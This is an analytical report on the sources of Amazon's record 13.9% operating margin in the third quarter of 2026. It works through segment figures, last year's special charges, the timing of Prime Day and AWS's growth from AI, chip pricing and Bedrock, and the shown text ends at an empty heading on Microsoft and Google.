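# Sources of Amazon's record 13.9% operating margin in the third quarter of 2026

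## What Amazon reported and how its operating margin is calculated

Amazon, the American online retailer and cloud-computing company, earned $28.1 billion of operating income on $201.9 billion of sales in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026. Dividing operating income by sales gives an operating margin of 13.9%, which the company announced as its highest ever (Amazon, 2026). In the same quarter of 2025, it earned $17.4 billion on sales of $180.2 billion, a margin of 9.7% (Amazon, 2025). Sales grew by 12% over the year, and operating income grew by 61%.

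Operating income grew faster than sales because costs grew more slowly. Costs, calculated as sales minus operating income, rose about 7%, from $162.7 billion in the 2025 quarter to $173.9 billion in the 2026 quarter. Of the $21.8 billion in additional sales, $10.7 billion, or nearly half, became operating income, a large share compared with the year before, when Amazon kept less than a tenth of its sales as operating income.

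### Operating income and the three segments

Operating income is sales minus the costs of running the business, before interest, investment gains and tax. Operating margin is operating income divided by sales. Amazon reports its operating costs in six categories. In the third quarter of 2025, these were $88.7 billion for cost of sales, $27.7 billion for fulfilment, $29.0 billion for technology and infrastructure, $11.7 billion for sales and marketing, and $2.9 billion each for administration and for other items.

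The purchase price of a data centre or an AI chip is not in that list. Amazon pays for these assets up front but deducts their price from operating income gradually, as depreciation, over each asset's useful life. This matters more than usual now because Amazon spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, according to *美股業績丨亞馬遜季績及指引均遜預期 市後股價一度瀉逾11%*, a report in the Hong Kong business daily 信報. That is about 2.75 times the quarter's operating income, and most of it will reduce profit in later periods.

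Amazon reports sales and profit for three segments. Amazon Web Services, or AWS, rents computing, storage and AI services to other organisations. The other two, North America and International, are the retail segments, which include online and physical stores, fees from outside sellers, Prime and other subscriptions, and advertising. Amazon's sales figures by type of business confirm this. In the third quarter of 2025, sales from everything except AWS totalled $147,163 million, exactly equal to the combined sales of North America and International.

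Advertising brought in $19.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about an eighth of retail sales. Amazon reports sales for advertising but not profit, so any profit from it appears only as a higher margin in the two retail segments.

Amazon has to divide some shared costs among its segments. According to the segment note to its accounts, it allocates its technology infrastructure, and the depreciation on it, based on how much each segment uses, with the majority going to AWS. Usage can shift from quarter to quarter with the season and with new products. The allocation therefore slightly affects each segment's margin but has no effect on the company's overall margin.

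The table below compares the two quarters, in billions of dollars. For 2026, it combines Amazon's announced figures with more precise ones from news reports. The AWS figures come from Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026), North American sales from 信報, and the company totals from *AWS云收入增长39% 亚马逊第三季度净利润下降2%、股价跌超5%* (2026) by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix. The 2026 margins are calculated from these figures.

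| Segment | Sales, Q3 2025 | Operating income | Margin | Sales, Q3 2026 | Operating income | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 106.27 | 4.79 | 4.5% | 112.85 | 8.7 | 7.7% |
| International | 40.90 | 1.20 | 2.9% | 43.1 | 1.6 | 3.7% |
| AWS | 33.01 | 11.43 | 34.6% | 45.98 | 17.77 | 38.6% |
| Amazon | 180.17 | 17.42 | 9.7% | 201.94 | 28.08 | 13.9% |

The company's margin is not the plain average of the three segment margins, which would be 16.7% for 2026. It is their average weighted by sales. North America made 55.9% of sales in the 2026 quarter, International 21.3% and AWS 22.8%, so:

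(0.559 × 7.7%) + (0.213 × 3.7%) + (0.228 × 38.6%) = 4.3% + 0.8% + 8.8% = 13.9%

The terms must add up to the company's operating margin because each one is a segment's share of total sales multiplied by its profit per dollar of sales. The segment's sales cancel, leaving its profit divided by the company's sales. The same sum for 2025 is 2.7% + 0.7% + 6.3% = 9.7%.

The company's margin can therefore rise when a segment earns more on each dollar of sales or when sales shift towards the segment with the highest margin. Both happened in this quarter. All three segments had higher margins than a year earlier, and AWS's share of sales rose from 18.3% to 22.8%. AWS earns about five times as much per dollar of sales as North America and about ten times as much as International, so a shift of a few percentage points in its share changes the company's margin considerably.

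### Why net income fell

Amazon's operating margin reached a record 13.9%, but its net income, the profit left after all expenses and taxes, fell from $21.2 billion to $20.7 billion.

The cause is the $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains that Amazon recorded in the third quarter of 2025 on its stake in Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. These gains count toward net income but not operating income. Amazon's operating income that quarter was $17.4 billion. Net income was that amount plus $10.7 billion of non-operating income, nearly all of it the Anthropic gains, minus $6.9 billion of tax and a small item for affiliates. Without the gains, income before tax would have been $18.7 billion instead of $28.2 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had no gain on that scale, and tax and non-operating items together subtracted $7.4 billion from operating income.

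The Anthropic stake has since affected Amazon's net income far more than this. Amazon (2026) reported $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains from the stake for the first quarter of 2026. For the second quarter, Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of other non-operating income, mostly from Anthropic, and net income of $62.6 billion, more than twice its operating income. Operating margin excludes these gains, which is the main reason to use it to judge how the business itself is doing.

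However, Anthropic also affects Amazon's operating income as a large AWS customer. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, reports from Anthropic's share prospectus that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud between May 2026 and April 2036. Anthropic's payments for computing count as AWS sales and therefore feed into operating income, and only changes in the value of Amazon's stake are excluded.

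### The record against earlier quarters

The following series uses Amazon's own quarterly figures, in billions of dollars.

| Quarter | Sales | Operating income | Operating margin | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 155.7 | 18.4 | 11.8% | 17.1 |
| Q2 2025 | 167.7 | 19.2 | 11.4% | 18.2 |
| Q3 2025 | 180.2 | 17.4 | 9.7% | 21.2 |
| Q4 2025 | 213.4 | 25.0 | 11.7% | 21.2 |
| Q1 2026 | 181.5 | 23.9 | 13.1% | 30.3 |
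| Q2 2026 | 200.6 | 27.5 | 13.7% | 62.6 |
| Q3 2026 | 201.9 | 28.1 | 13.9% | 20.7 |

The 13.9% margin is only slightly above the previous high of 13.7%, set one quarter earlier. The year-on-year increase of 4.2 percentage points looks large partly because the margin in the third quarter of 2025 was the lowest in the series, and that quarter included $4.3 billion of special charges.

Amazon's operating margin is steadier when measured over four quarters at a time. In the twelve months to September 2026, Amazon had operating income of $104.4 billion on sales of $797.5 billion, a margin of 13.1%. The margin was 11.0% in the twelve months to September 2025, so it rose by 2.1 percentage points, half as much as in the single-quarter comparison. Each twelve-month period also includes one Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale for Prime members, while the two quarters in the single-quarter comparison do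 not each include one.

Amazon's operating margin rose to a record 13.9% in the third quarter of 2026, even though every segment's margin fell from the second quarter: North America's from 7.9% to 7.7%, International's from 4.1% to 3.7%, and AWS's from 39.4% to 38.6%. The overall margin rose because AWS, the segment with the highest margin, made up a larger share of sales. AWS sales grew by $3.7 billion while retail sales, without Prime Day, fell by about $2.4 billion, raising AWS's share of the total from 21.1% to 22.8%.

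A one-time gain of about $0.6 billion on an energy contract lifted AWS's second-quarter profit, according to *亚马逊已成英伟达“打工仔”？* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese firm Dolphin Research (海豚研究). Without that gain, AWS's second-quarter margin would have been about 38%, and its third-quarter margin would be a small improvement.

### Forecasts and the share price

In July, Amazon told investors to expect third-quarter operating income of $22.5 billion to $26.5 billion. Actual operating income was $1.6 billion above the top of that range. Even the most favourable end of the guidance, $26.5 billion on $202.0 billion of sales, would have produced a margin of 13.1%, short of a record.

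However, Amazon's guidance is habitually cautious, and investors know it. In February, Amazon (2026) forecast at most $21.5 billion for the first quarter and earned $23.9 billion. In April, it forecast at most $24.0 billion for the second quarter and earned $27.5 billion. It exceeded the top of its forecast by less in the third quarter than in either of the first two.

Amazon beat analysts' forecasts, which are a harder test. Analysts had expected operating income of $26.06 billion and a margin of 12.9%, according to 东方财富网's *亚马逊第三季度AWS净销售额459.8亿美元 高于预期* (2026), a bulletin on the Chinese financial portal East Money. Operating income was nearly 8% higher than forecast, and the margin was a full percentage point higher. The North American margin also beat expectations, at 7.7% against a forecast of 6.61%, and 海豚研究 put AWS operating income about 12% above the consensus.

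Sales were slightly below forecast, and earnings per share were $1.89 against an expected $1.97. Operating income was $2 billion higher than expected, so the shortfall in earnings per share almost certainly came from tax or non-operating items.

Amazon's shares still fell after the results came out. They had lost 4.25% in Thursday's regular session, before the release, and 凤凰网科技 reported a further drop of 5.24% in after-hours trading. Other reports gave the drop at other times that evening. ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates, but posts solid sales gains* (2026) put it at more than 6%, and 信報 reported a loss of more than 11% at the worst point, which later shrank by about half.

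Herrera attributes the unease to weaker advertising and to spending on AI data centres, which had made free cash flow deeply negative. 信報 reports that capital expenditure was more than 30% above forecasts. Some investors had also expected more from AWS than the published consensus. 海豚研究 says optimistic funds wanted AWS to grow at least 43% with a margin of at least 40%. It grew 39.3%, with a margin a little under 39%.

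Amazon forecast fourth-quarter operating income of $28.5 billion to $33.5 billion. The midpoint, $31.0 billion, is below the $33.0 billion that analysts expected. Together with the midpoint of Amazon's sales forecast, it implies an operating margin of 12.7%, which would be higher than the 11.7% of the previous fourth quarter but lower than the third quarter's record 13.9%. Amazon tends to forecast low, so the figure is probably better read as a cautious minimum than as a prediction.

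### Four explanations

The rise from 9.7% to 13.9% has four possible explanations. Much of it may come from the comparison, since one-time charges lowered the margin in the 2025 quarter and Amazon has since moved Prime Day out of the third quarter. AWS may have produced the rise by growing much faster than the rest of the company while earning a margin several times higher. The retail business may have contributed more than is usually recognised, through cheaper delivery, more advertising and fewer office jobs. Or the margin may be high partly because Amazon is already selling AI computing while much of its spending on data centres and chips has yet to be recorded as depreciation.

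## Last year's charges and the moved Prime Day

Last year's $4.3 billion of special charges explain more than half of the 4.2-point rise in the margin, because they lowered the starting point. Moving Prime Day also took a large batch of discounted sales out of the quarter, but the argument that this helped raise the margin is much weaker.

### The two special charges of 2025

The larger charge, $2.5 billion, was for a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US regulator for consumer protection and competition. The FTC had sued Amazon for enrolling customers in Prime without their clear consent and for making the subscription hard to cancel. Amazon booked the charge in its North America segment under "other operating expense", which rose to $2.875 billion that quarter from $262 million a year earlier.

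Brian Olsavsky, Amazon's chief financial officer, said in the *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) that North America's margin would have been 6.9% instead of 4.5% without the settlement. It was 7.7% in the 2026 quarter, so nearly three-quarters of the segment's apparent improvement comes from the absence of the settlement.

The other $1.8 billion was estimated severance costs, mostly for job cuts Amazon was planning. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025) reports that the company confirmed 14,000 corporate layoffs in the same week as its results, about four weeks after the quarter ended. Amazon said the cuts would make it leaner, "with fewer layers and more ownership". The 2025 quarter therefore included severance costs for people who were mostly still employed when it ended.

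Amazon did not split the severance by segment when it reported the quarter. Olsavsky said that it affected all three segments and that most of it went into technology and infrastructure, sales and marketing, and administration. He also said that International's margin would have risen from a year earlier without the severance, which sets a lower limit on that segment's share. The margin had been 3.6% in the third quarter of 2024. To beat that on 2025 sales of $40.9 billion, International needed more than $1.48 billion of operating income, and it reported $1.20 billion. Its share of the severance was therefore at least $0.28 billion, which leaves at most $1.52 billion for North America and AWS together.

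This is still a wide range, and it matters most for AWS. Every $0.5 billion of severance in AWS lowered the segment's 2025 margin, reported as 34.6%, by 1.5 points. If AWS had borne the whole $1.52 billion, its margin without severance would have been 39.2%, higher than the 38.6% of the record quarter. The true figure must be lower, because North America bore some of the cost too. But part of the 4-point rise in AWS's reported margin comes from the absence of severance, and Amazon's published figures do not show how much.

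The split doesn't affect the company-wide margin. Without the two charges, Amazon's operating income in the 2025 quarter would have been $21.7 billion. On sales of $180.2 billion, that is an adjusted margin (one recalculated without named one-time items) of 12.1%. The rise to 13.9% is then 1.8 points instead of 4.2, and the charges account for the other 2.4 points, or 56% of the total. Olsavsky pointed out that, without the charges, operating income in the 2025 quarter would have been $1.2 billion above the top of the company's forecast.

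Severance is arguably a recurring cost, since Amazon booked another $730 million of it in the next quarter. That quarter also included $1.1 billion for Italian tax disputes and a lawsuit, and $610 million of impairments, which are reductions in the recorded value of assets. With only the FTC settlement removed, the 2025 margin would be 11.1% and the rise 2.8 points. The comparisons below remove both the settlement and the severance because that is a harsher test of the record.

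### One-time gains in the second quarter of 2026

The previous record, 13.7% in the second quarter of 2026, also needs adjusting, but downward. Operating income in that quarter included about $1.2 billion of one-time gains. Roughly half was the gain 海豚研究 identified on an AWS energy contract, and the rest came from refunds of import tariffs. Such contracts change in value with the price of power, and Amazon has to record the change as a profit or loss even though it has sold nothing. Without the $1.2 billion, the second-quarter margin would have been 13.1%.

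The table below applies these adjustments to the last five quarters. Dollar amounts are in billions, and the adjusted margins are calculated from Amazon's figures.

| Quarter | Operating income | One-time items removed | Adjusted operating income | Reported margin | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 17.4 | +4.3 | 21.7 | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Q4 2025 | 25.0 | +2.4 | 27.4 | 11.7% | 12.8% |
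| Q1 2026 | 23.9 | none | 23.9 | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 27.5 | −1.2 | 26.3 | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| Q3 2026 | 28.1 | none named | 28.1 | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The reported margin jumped between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then barely rose. The adjusted margin climbed more evenly. In the record quarter, it rose 0.8 points from the previous quarter, compared with 0.2 points for the reported margin.

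Much of this lead is probably seasonal, however. Amazon pays many employees partly in shares, and the cost of those awards peaks in the second quarter. That cost fell by $1.4 billion from the second quarter to the third in 2024 and by $1.7 billion in 2025. A similar fall from the $6.0 billion recorded in the second quarter of 2026 would alone add 0.7 to 0.8 points to the third-quarter margin, about the whole lead. The margin also rose between the same two quarters in 2024, from 9.9% to 11.0%, and in 2025, from 11.4% to 12.1% excluding the special charges. The comparison with the previous year avoids this problem because both third quarters come after the peak in share award costs.

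The record quarter may also have included one-time gains. Amazon identified none in operating income in its third-quarter release, but that does not rule them out, because it did not identify the $1.2 billion gain in its second-quarter release either. Amazon's July forecast for the third quarter assumed no effect from revaluing energy contracts, so any gain from revaluing them would have come on top of the forecast and could partly explain why Amazon beat it.

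Relatively small one-time gains could account for the record on reported figures. If the third quarter included more than $0.44 billion of them, its margin without them would be below the 13.7% that Amazon reported for the second quarter. The gains would have to exceed $1.6 billion to bring it below the second quarter's adjusted margin of 13.1%. If they matched the second quarter's $1.2 billion, the third quarter's adjusted margin would be 13.3%, still about 1.3 points above the adjusted figure for 2025.

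### What moving Prime Day did to the margin

In 2025, Prime Day fell entirely in the third quarter. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called it the company's biggest ever, and EMARKETER's *Amazon’s Q3 results highlight AI’s growing influence across the organization* listed the "extended" sale among the reasons Amazon beat expectations that quarter. In 2026, Amazon held the event in the second quarter in most large countries, so little of it fell in the record third quarter.

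Amazon put the cost at about 4 points of sales growth. Four per cent of the previous year's $180.2 billion is $7.2 billion. In July, Amazon had defined the figure a little differently, as the difference in growth with Prime Day taken out of both years, and put it at "nearly" 4 points. On that definition the amount is nearer $6 billion. Growth of 16% to $201.9 billion implies a 2025 base of about $174 billion, which is $6 billion less than Amazon actually sold. (This ignores the smaller countries that still held the event in the third quarter of 2026.)

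Second-quarter growth provides a rough check, since the Prime Day sales moved into that quarter. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, growth excluding currency effects rose from 9% to 15% in online stores, from 12% to 16% in services to outside sellers, and from 22% to 26% in advertising. Based on sales in the second quarter of 2025, the extra growth equals $3.7 billion, $1.6 billion and $0.6 billion, or $5.9 billion in total. Some of it may not come from Prime Day, and Amazon rounds these growth rates to whole percentages, but the total is close to the lower estimate.

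A company's margin rises when it loses sales that earn less than its average. Adding $7 billion of sales back to the record quarter therefore lowers the margin if Amazon earns less than 13.9% on Prime Day, and has almost no effect if it earns about 14%. Amazon does not publish its Prime Day profit, so the table shows calculated results for three assumed values. For consistency, it also shows calculated results for the second quarter of 2026 after removing the same $7 billion, both with and without the one-time gains.

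| Margin on Prime Day sales | Q3 2026 with Prime Day added | Q2 2026 without Prime Day | Q2 2026 without Prime Day or one-time gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.4% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 14.0% | 13.4% |
| 14% | 13.9% | 13.7% | 13.1% |

If Prime Day were added to the third quarter, that quarter's margin would still exceed the second quarter's reported 13.7% as long as Amazon earned a margin of more than about 7.5% on the event. But this comparison counts Prime Day in both quarters. If Prime Day had taken place only in the third quarter, that quarter would have had the higher margin only if the event earned about 11% or more. At a Prime Day margin of 5%, the second quarter would have set the record at 14.0%, and Amazon would have announced it in July.

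Without the one-time gains, the third quarter has the higher margin as long as Prime Day's own margin is above about 2%. Which quarter holds the record therefore depends on when Prime Day falls and on some gains unrelated to trading, but the general level of margins depends on them much less. Every figure in the table lies between 13.1% and 14.2%, while the adjusted margins for the same two quarters of 2025 were 11.4% and 12.1%.

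Moving Prime Day changes the comparison with 2025 by at most half a percentage point, unless Amazon loses money on the event. If Prime Day's margin is 0%, the adjusted rise shrinks from 1.8 points to 1.4. At 5% the rise is about 1.6 points, and at 14% it stays at 1.8. Using $6 billion instead of $7 billion makes the effect slightly smaller.

It is hard to guess how profitable Prime Day is. Amazon cuts prices and has to deliver many parcels quickly, which lowers the margin. It also collects fees from outside sellers and sells them advertising, which should raise it. *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11% after Prime Day moves* (Rijo, 2026) shows that the advertising is not trivial.

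The year-on-year figures do not support the idea that the record margin came from moving a low-margin Prime Day out of the third quarter. If Prime Day earned nothing, moving it to the second quarter would have raised the third-quarter margin by about half a point and lowered the second-quarter margin by about the same amount. The rise over 2025 would then have been nearly a full point larger in the third quarter than in the second. After adjustments, the margin rose 1.8 points in the third quarter and 1.7 in the second. Taken at face value, this would mean that Amazon earns roughly 10% on Prime Day sales, well above the average for its retail segments. A few hundred million dollars of unrelated costs in either quarter, or an undisclosed gain in the third, would change this estimate substantially.

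### The second and third quarters together

Combining the second and third quarters of each year avoids the need to guess Prime Day's margin, because each total includes one Prime Day, whichever quarter it fell in. Each total also includes the seasonal peak in share awards. The table shows the results in billions of dollars, with totals and margins calculated from Amazon's quarterly figures.

| April to September | 2025 | 2026 |
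|---|---|---|
| Sales | 347.9 | 402.5 |
| Reported operating income | 36.6 | 55.5 |
| Reported margin | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| One-time items removed | +4.3 | −1.2 |
| Adjusted operating income | 40.9 | 54.3 |
| Adjusted margin | 11.8% | 13.5% |

The reported margin rose by 3.3 points and the adjusted margin by 1.7. The adjusted rise is very close to the 1.8 points for the third quarter alone, which is another reason to think that the timing of Prime Day had little effect. The largest remaining doubt is whether the record quarter included gains that Amazon did not name in its release. Each $1 billion of such gains would lower the 2026 figure by a quarter of a point, so erasing the improvement would take about $7 billion, a quarter of the operating income Amazon reported for the quarter.

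The result is similar over a full year. With the same one-time items removed, the margin rose 1.6 points, from 11.6% in the twelve months to September 2025 to 13.2% in the twelve months to September 2026. Amazon's underlying margin therefore improved by somewhat less than 2 points, well under half of the 4.2-point rise in the headline comparison. On the $402.5 billion of sales from April to September, that improvement is still worth about $7 billion of operating income that neither last year's charges nor the date of Prime Day can explain.

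## AWS: faster growth at a higher margin

AWS, which makes up less than a quarter of Amazon's sales, produced at least three-quarters of the growth in operating income, excluding last year's special charges. Without those charges, Amazon's operating income rose by $6.4 billion over the year, from $21.7 billion to $28.1 billion. AWS's reported operating income rose by $6.3 billion, or 55%, from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. Up to $1.5 billion of the AWS increase may be due to severance costs that did not recur, so AWS contributed between $4.8 billion and $6.3 billion of the company's $6.4 billion increase.

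Amazon moved Prime Day out of the quarter, which somewhat inflates AWS's share of the growth in this comparison. If Amazon earns about 10% on the event, the move cost the retail segments around $0.7 billion in profit. With that added back, AWS still accounts for at least two-thirds of the growth.

According to MBI Deep Dives' *Amazon 3Q'25 Update* (2025), AWS's sales growth had only just passed 20% again in the third quarter of 2025, after ten quarters below it. Growth was 28% in the first quarter of 2026. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) put it at 37% in the second quarter and 39.3% in the third, the fastest in nearly five years. AWS's third-quarter sales were $13.0 billion higher than a year earlier, which accounted for 60% of the growth in Amazon's total sales.

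### AWS's share of Amazon's profit

AWS's share of Amazon's reported operating income fell from 66% to 63% over the year, even though AWS is credited with producing the record margin. The share fell because the FTC settlement had raised it in 2025 by taking $2.5 billion out of North America's profit and nothing out of AWS's.

Without the charges, AWS's share in 2025 was between 53%, if AWS bore none of the severance, and 60%, if it bore the maximum of about $1.5 billion. The share has therefore risen by 4 to 11 points.

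The 2026 quarters need less adjusting. The table gives dollar amounts in billions, with margins and shares calculated from Amazon's figures. The second-quarter figures exclude the one-time gains, including the one on an energy contract.

| Quarter | AWS sales | AWS operating income | AWS margin | Share of Amazon's operating income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025, without special charges | 33.0 | 11.4 to 13.0 | 34.6% to 39.2% | 53% to 60% |
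| Q1 2026 | 37.6 | 14.2 | 37.8% | 59% |
| Q2 2026, without one-time gains | 42.2 | 16.0 | 38.0% | 61% |
| Q3 2026 | 46.0 | 17.8 | 38.6% | 63% |

Prime Day raised retail profit in the second quarter, which lowered AWS's share of profit, so it is fairer to compare the first and third quarters. Between them, AWS's sales grew by $8.4 billion and its operating income by $3.6 billion. AWS kept about 43% of the additional sales as operating income, compared with 38% of all its sales in the first quarter.

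This is good evidence that the newest business, much of it AI, has not yet lowered the segment's margin. It does not mean that AI has a 43% margin, because some costs, such as salaries, probably grew more slowly than sales, which would raise that figure regardless of what AWS was selling.

Investors had some reason to expect a lower margin, because AI computing needs expensive chips with short useful lives, and their depreciation reduces AWS's profit. The older services, the shortage of capacity, Amazon's own chips and the Bedrock service may have kept the margin up. Amazon has disclosed something about each, but not how much any of them adds to the margin.

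### Older services still bring in most of the sales

AI is still a fairly small part of AWS. In April, Jassy told analysts that AWS's AI services were selling at an annual rate of more than $15 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). That was about a tenth of AWS's total rate of $150 billion. By the third quarter, the total had reached $184 billion. Even if AI had supplied all of that growth, it would make up only a little over a quarter of AWS's sales.

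The true share is probably lower, because the older services are growing too. Amazon calls these "core" services, and they include ordinary computing and storage. On the third-quarter earnings call, Jassy said core computing and storage sales were growing at their fastest rate in years. He also said core margins had long been high, and credited two decades of experience in running the business cheaply.

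Amazon doesn't publish a margin for AWS's core business, which excludes AI, but the size of the AI business limits what that margin could have been. AWS as a whole had an operating margin of 37.8% in the first quarter. If AI made up a tenth of sales and had a 20% margin, the core margin was just under 40%. If AI earned nothing, the core margin was 42%, and AI lowered AWS's overall margin by only about four points.

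AI customers also buy core services. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by using other software, do much of their work on ordinary processors, and some later stages of model training run on them too. Olsavsky said in April that core demand rises as customers spend more on AI, and that Amazon expects this link to strengthen. If that is right, the margin on AI services alone understates what AI contributes to AWS, though Amazon has not said how much of the growth in core sales is due to AI spending.

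### Scarce capacity and higher prices

On a podcast released six days before the results, Jassy said that AWS capacity for 2027 was "largely sold out" and that "a good chunk" of 2028 had gone too, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Large AWS Capacity Blocks Are Sold Out for 2026* (2026). This applies to the large blocks that customers commit to in advance. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that AWS reserves some capacity for Bedrock and for customers who rent on demand. Engineers discussing Jassy's remarks nevertheless reported trouble getting even ordinary servers on demand.

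Fuller data centres raise AWS's margin even when prices stay the same. Much of the cost of a server is the purchase of the machine and the building that houses it, which AWS pays for whether or not a customer is using the server. Each additional hour of use that a customer pays for therefore brings in far more than it adds to costs. Amazon does not publish how much of its capacity is idle, so the size of this effect is unknown.

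Long contracts should help in the same way. Aran Khanna of Archera, which offers insurance-backed cloud cost management, said at AWS's annual conference that AI is forcing customers into multiyear commitments for GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing (Stevens, 2026, *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*). Khanna has a commercial interest in saying this, but it fits with what Jassy said about capacity selling years ahead.

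AWS has also raised some of its prices. The clearest case is Capacity Blocks, a service that lets customers reserve AI chips for a set period and pay up front. AWS raised these prices by about 15% in January. It raised them again by about 20% in July, according to The Next Web's *AWS raises GPU prices 20% as the memory crunch bites*. AWS confirmed the second increase and said that the prices change "periodically based on supply and demand."

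A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips cost $34.61 an hour in most regions before January and $39.80 after that month's increase, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, the price list that ran until October, listed the same server at $47.76, a combined increase of 38%. In Northern California, however, the price fell by 4%, from $49.75 after the January increase to $47.76 on the later list.

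海豚研究 cites news reports that AWS raised its reserved GPU prices in four successive quarters, by a total of 50% to 70%. The price list supports only part of this. Increases of 15% and then 20% compound to exactly 38%, so the server above cannot also have had a lasting price rise in April. An increase of 10% to 20% in October could have brought the total to between 52% and 66%, but too late to affect the record quarter.

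Even the confirmed price increases probably did little for AWS's margin, because they apply only to Capacity Blocks. The Next Web reports that AWS kept prices fixed on its other purchase options and that the July increase did not apply to Amazon's own Trainium chips. Amazon does not publish sales of Capacity Blocks. If they were $1 billion a quarter at the prices before July, a 20% increase would add $0.2 billion of sales at almost no extra cost, which would raise AWS's margin by about a quarter of a percentage point and Amazon's by less than a tenth of a point. The $1 billion figure may well be too high, since all of AWS's AI services together brought in only about $4 billion in the first quarter.

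On the earnings call, Jassy said that the long-term economics of AWS do not depend on scarcity, but he also said that short-term capacity on the previous generation of Trainium was selling for more than in the first half of the year. Older chips normally lose value when better ones arrive, so the shortage appears to be raising prices and helping AWS now. Nobody can test Jassy's claim about the long term until supply catches up.

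The shortage also raises AWS's own costs. Nvidia told customers in August that its systems would cost over 15% more from early 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). AWS may need some of its price increases just to maintain its margin.

### Amazon's own chips

The two main chips Amazon designs for its data centres are Trainium, an AI chip that competes with Nvidia's GPUs, and Graviton, a general-purpose processor. The price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit. Amazon avoids paying that profit when it uses its own chips, though it has to pay for the design work. A cheaper chip means less depreciation for each hour of computing that AWS sells.

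In April, Jassy said Amazon expected Trainium to save tens of billions of dollars of capital expenditure each year and to provide "several hundred basis points of operating margin advantage" over using other companies' chips for inference. A hundred basis points is one percentage point, and inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests.

That advantage applies only to inference. Jassy said on the October call that inference accounted for "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). If inference is 60% of AI sales, and AI is between a tenth and a quarter of AWS's sales, then inference is between 6% and 15% of AWS's sales. An advantage of three to five points on that part adds roughly 0.2 to 0.8 points to AWS's overall margin, which is useful but small beside a margin of 38.6%. This estimate compares AWS with a hypothetical AWS that buys all its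 chips, so it does not measure how much the margin rose over the year.

The benefit of Graviton is harder to estimate, but it could be larger because ordinary computing is a much bigger business. According to MarketBeat's transcript, 98% of the thousand largest customers of EC2, AWS's server rental service, use Graviton. Amazon says the chip gives customers up to 40% better price-performance than rival processors, but that figure doesn't measure what Amazon earns from it.

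Amazon passes on some of the savings from its chips to customers. Jassy said that customers saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter by using them, equal to about 4% of AWS's sales. Amazon has not said how much of the savings it keeps. Lower prices could still help AWS's profit by attracting customers. Demand for the chips is strong, and by April Amazon had more than $225 billion of revenue commitments for Trainium.

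Amazon has also got more work out of chips it already owns. Olsavsky said that in 2025 it quadrupled the rate at which Trainium2, its second-generation chip, processes tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. The chips cost no more to own at the higher rate, so if AWS charges by the token and its prices fall less than fourfold, the margin rises. This could matter more than the saving on the purchase price, but Amazon has not published the prices or costs needed to check.

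Jassy also pointed to AWS's data centres. AWS owns or leases for long periods the data centres that hold most of its capacity. Jassy said that relying on "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI computing, lowers a cloud provider's operating margin by about 35 percentage points. Amazon published no calculation behind this figure, and Jassy was making a case against competitors.

### Bedrock and the margin on AI

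Bedrock sells access to AI models from several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Customers send requests to models that AWS runs, so they do not have to rent and manage the chips. Amazon reported that the number of tokens Bedrock processed grew nearly 17-fold over the year and that spending on it by Fortune 500 companies grew nearly sevenfold. Jassy called Bedrock the fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service in AWS's history and said it could become as large as EC2.

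海豚研究 argues that Bedrock's margin is clearly above AWS's average, and that this is why AI did not lower the segment's margin. Part of the argument rests on Amazon's statements that Bedrock runs most of its inference on Trainium and that the chip is cheaper for Amazon to use. Selling a model's answers along with security and other services could also bring in more per chip than renting out the chip.

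However, the evidence does not show that Bedrock's margin is above AWS's 38.6%, though Bedrock may well be more profitable than plain chip rental. Amazon does not publish Bedrock's profit or what it pays Anthropic and OpenAI when customers use their models, and those payments could take much of the revenue. The growth figures do not settle the question either, because the increase in tokens covers all customers while the increase in spending covers only Fortune 500 companies.

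Amazon does not report a separate margin for AI as a whole. The closest it has come is Jassy's October statement, reported by Millward, that AI margins were rising fast and were "well ahead" of the core business's margins at a comparable stage. He said this was true despite the high cost of memory chips and depreciation from capital expenditure.

The comparison sets a low bar. Three years after its launch, AWS had annual sales of only $58 million, according to Jassy in April, so it had little revenue over which to spread its fixed costs. The AI services reached more than $15 billion in about the same time and would be expected to be more profitable than AWS was at that age. Jassy also compared AI with core's past rather than its present, which suggests that AI is still less profitable than core is today.

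The steady overall margin gives some support to the claim that AI margins are improving. Suppose that core earned 40% throughout and that AI grew from 10% of AWS's sales in the first quarter to 20% in the third. AI's margin would then have had to rise from 18% to 33% to produce the margins AWS reported. These inputs are only illustrative, and with a core margin of 42%, AI's margin would have had to rise even more, from about zero to 25%. But if AI earns less than core and is becoming a larger part of AWS, the overall margin can rise only if at least one of the two has become more profitable.

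### Microsoft and Google

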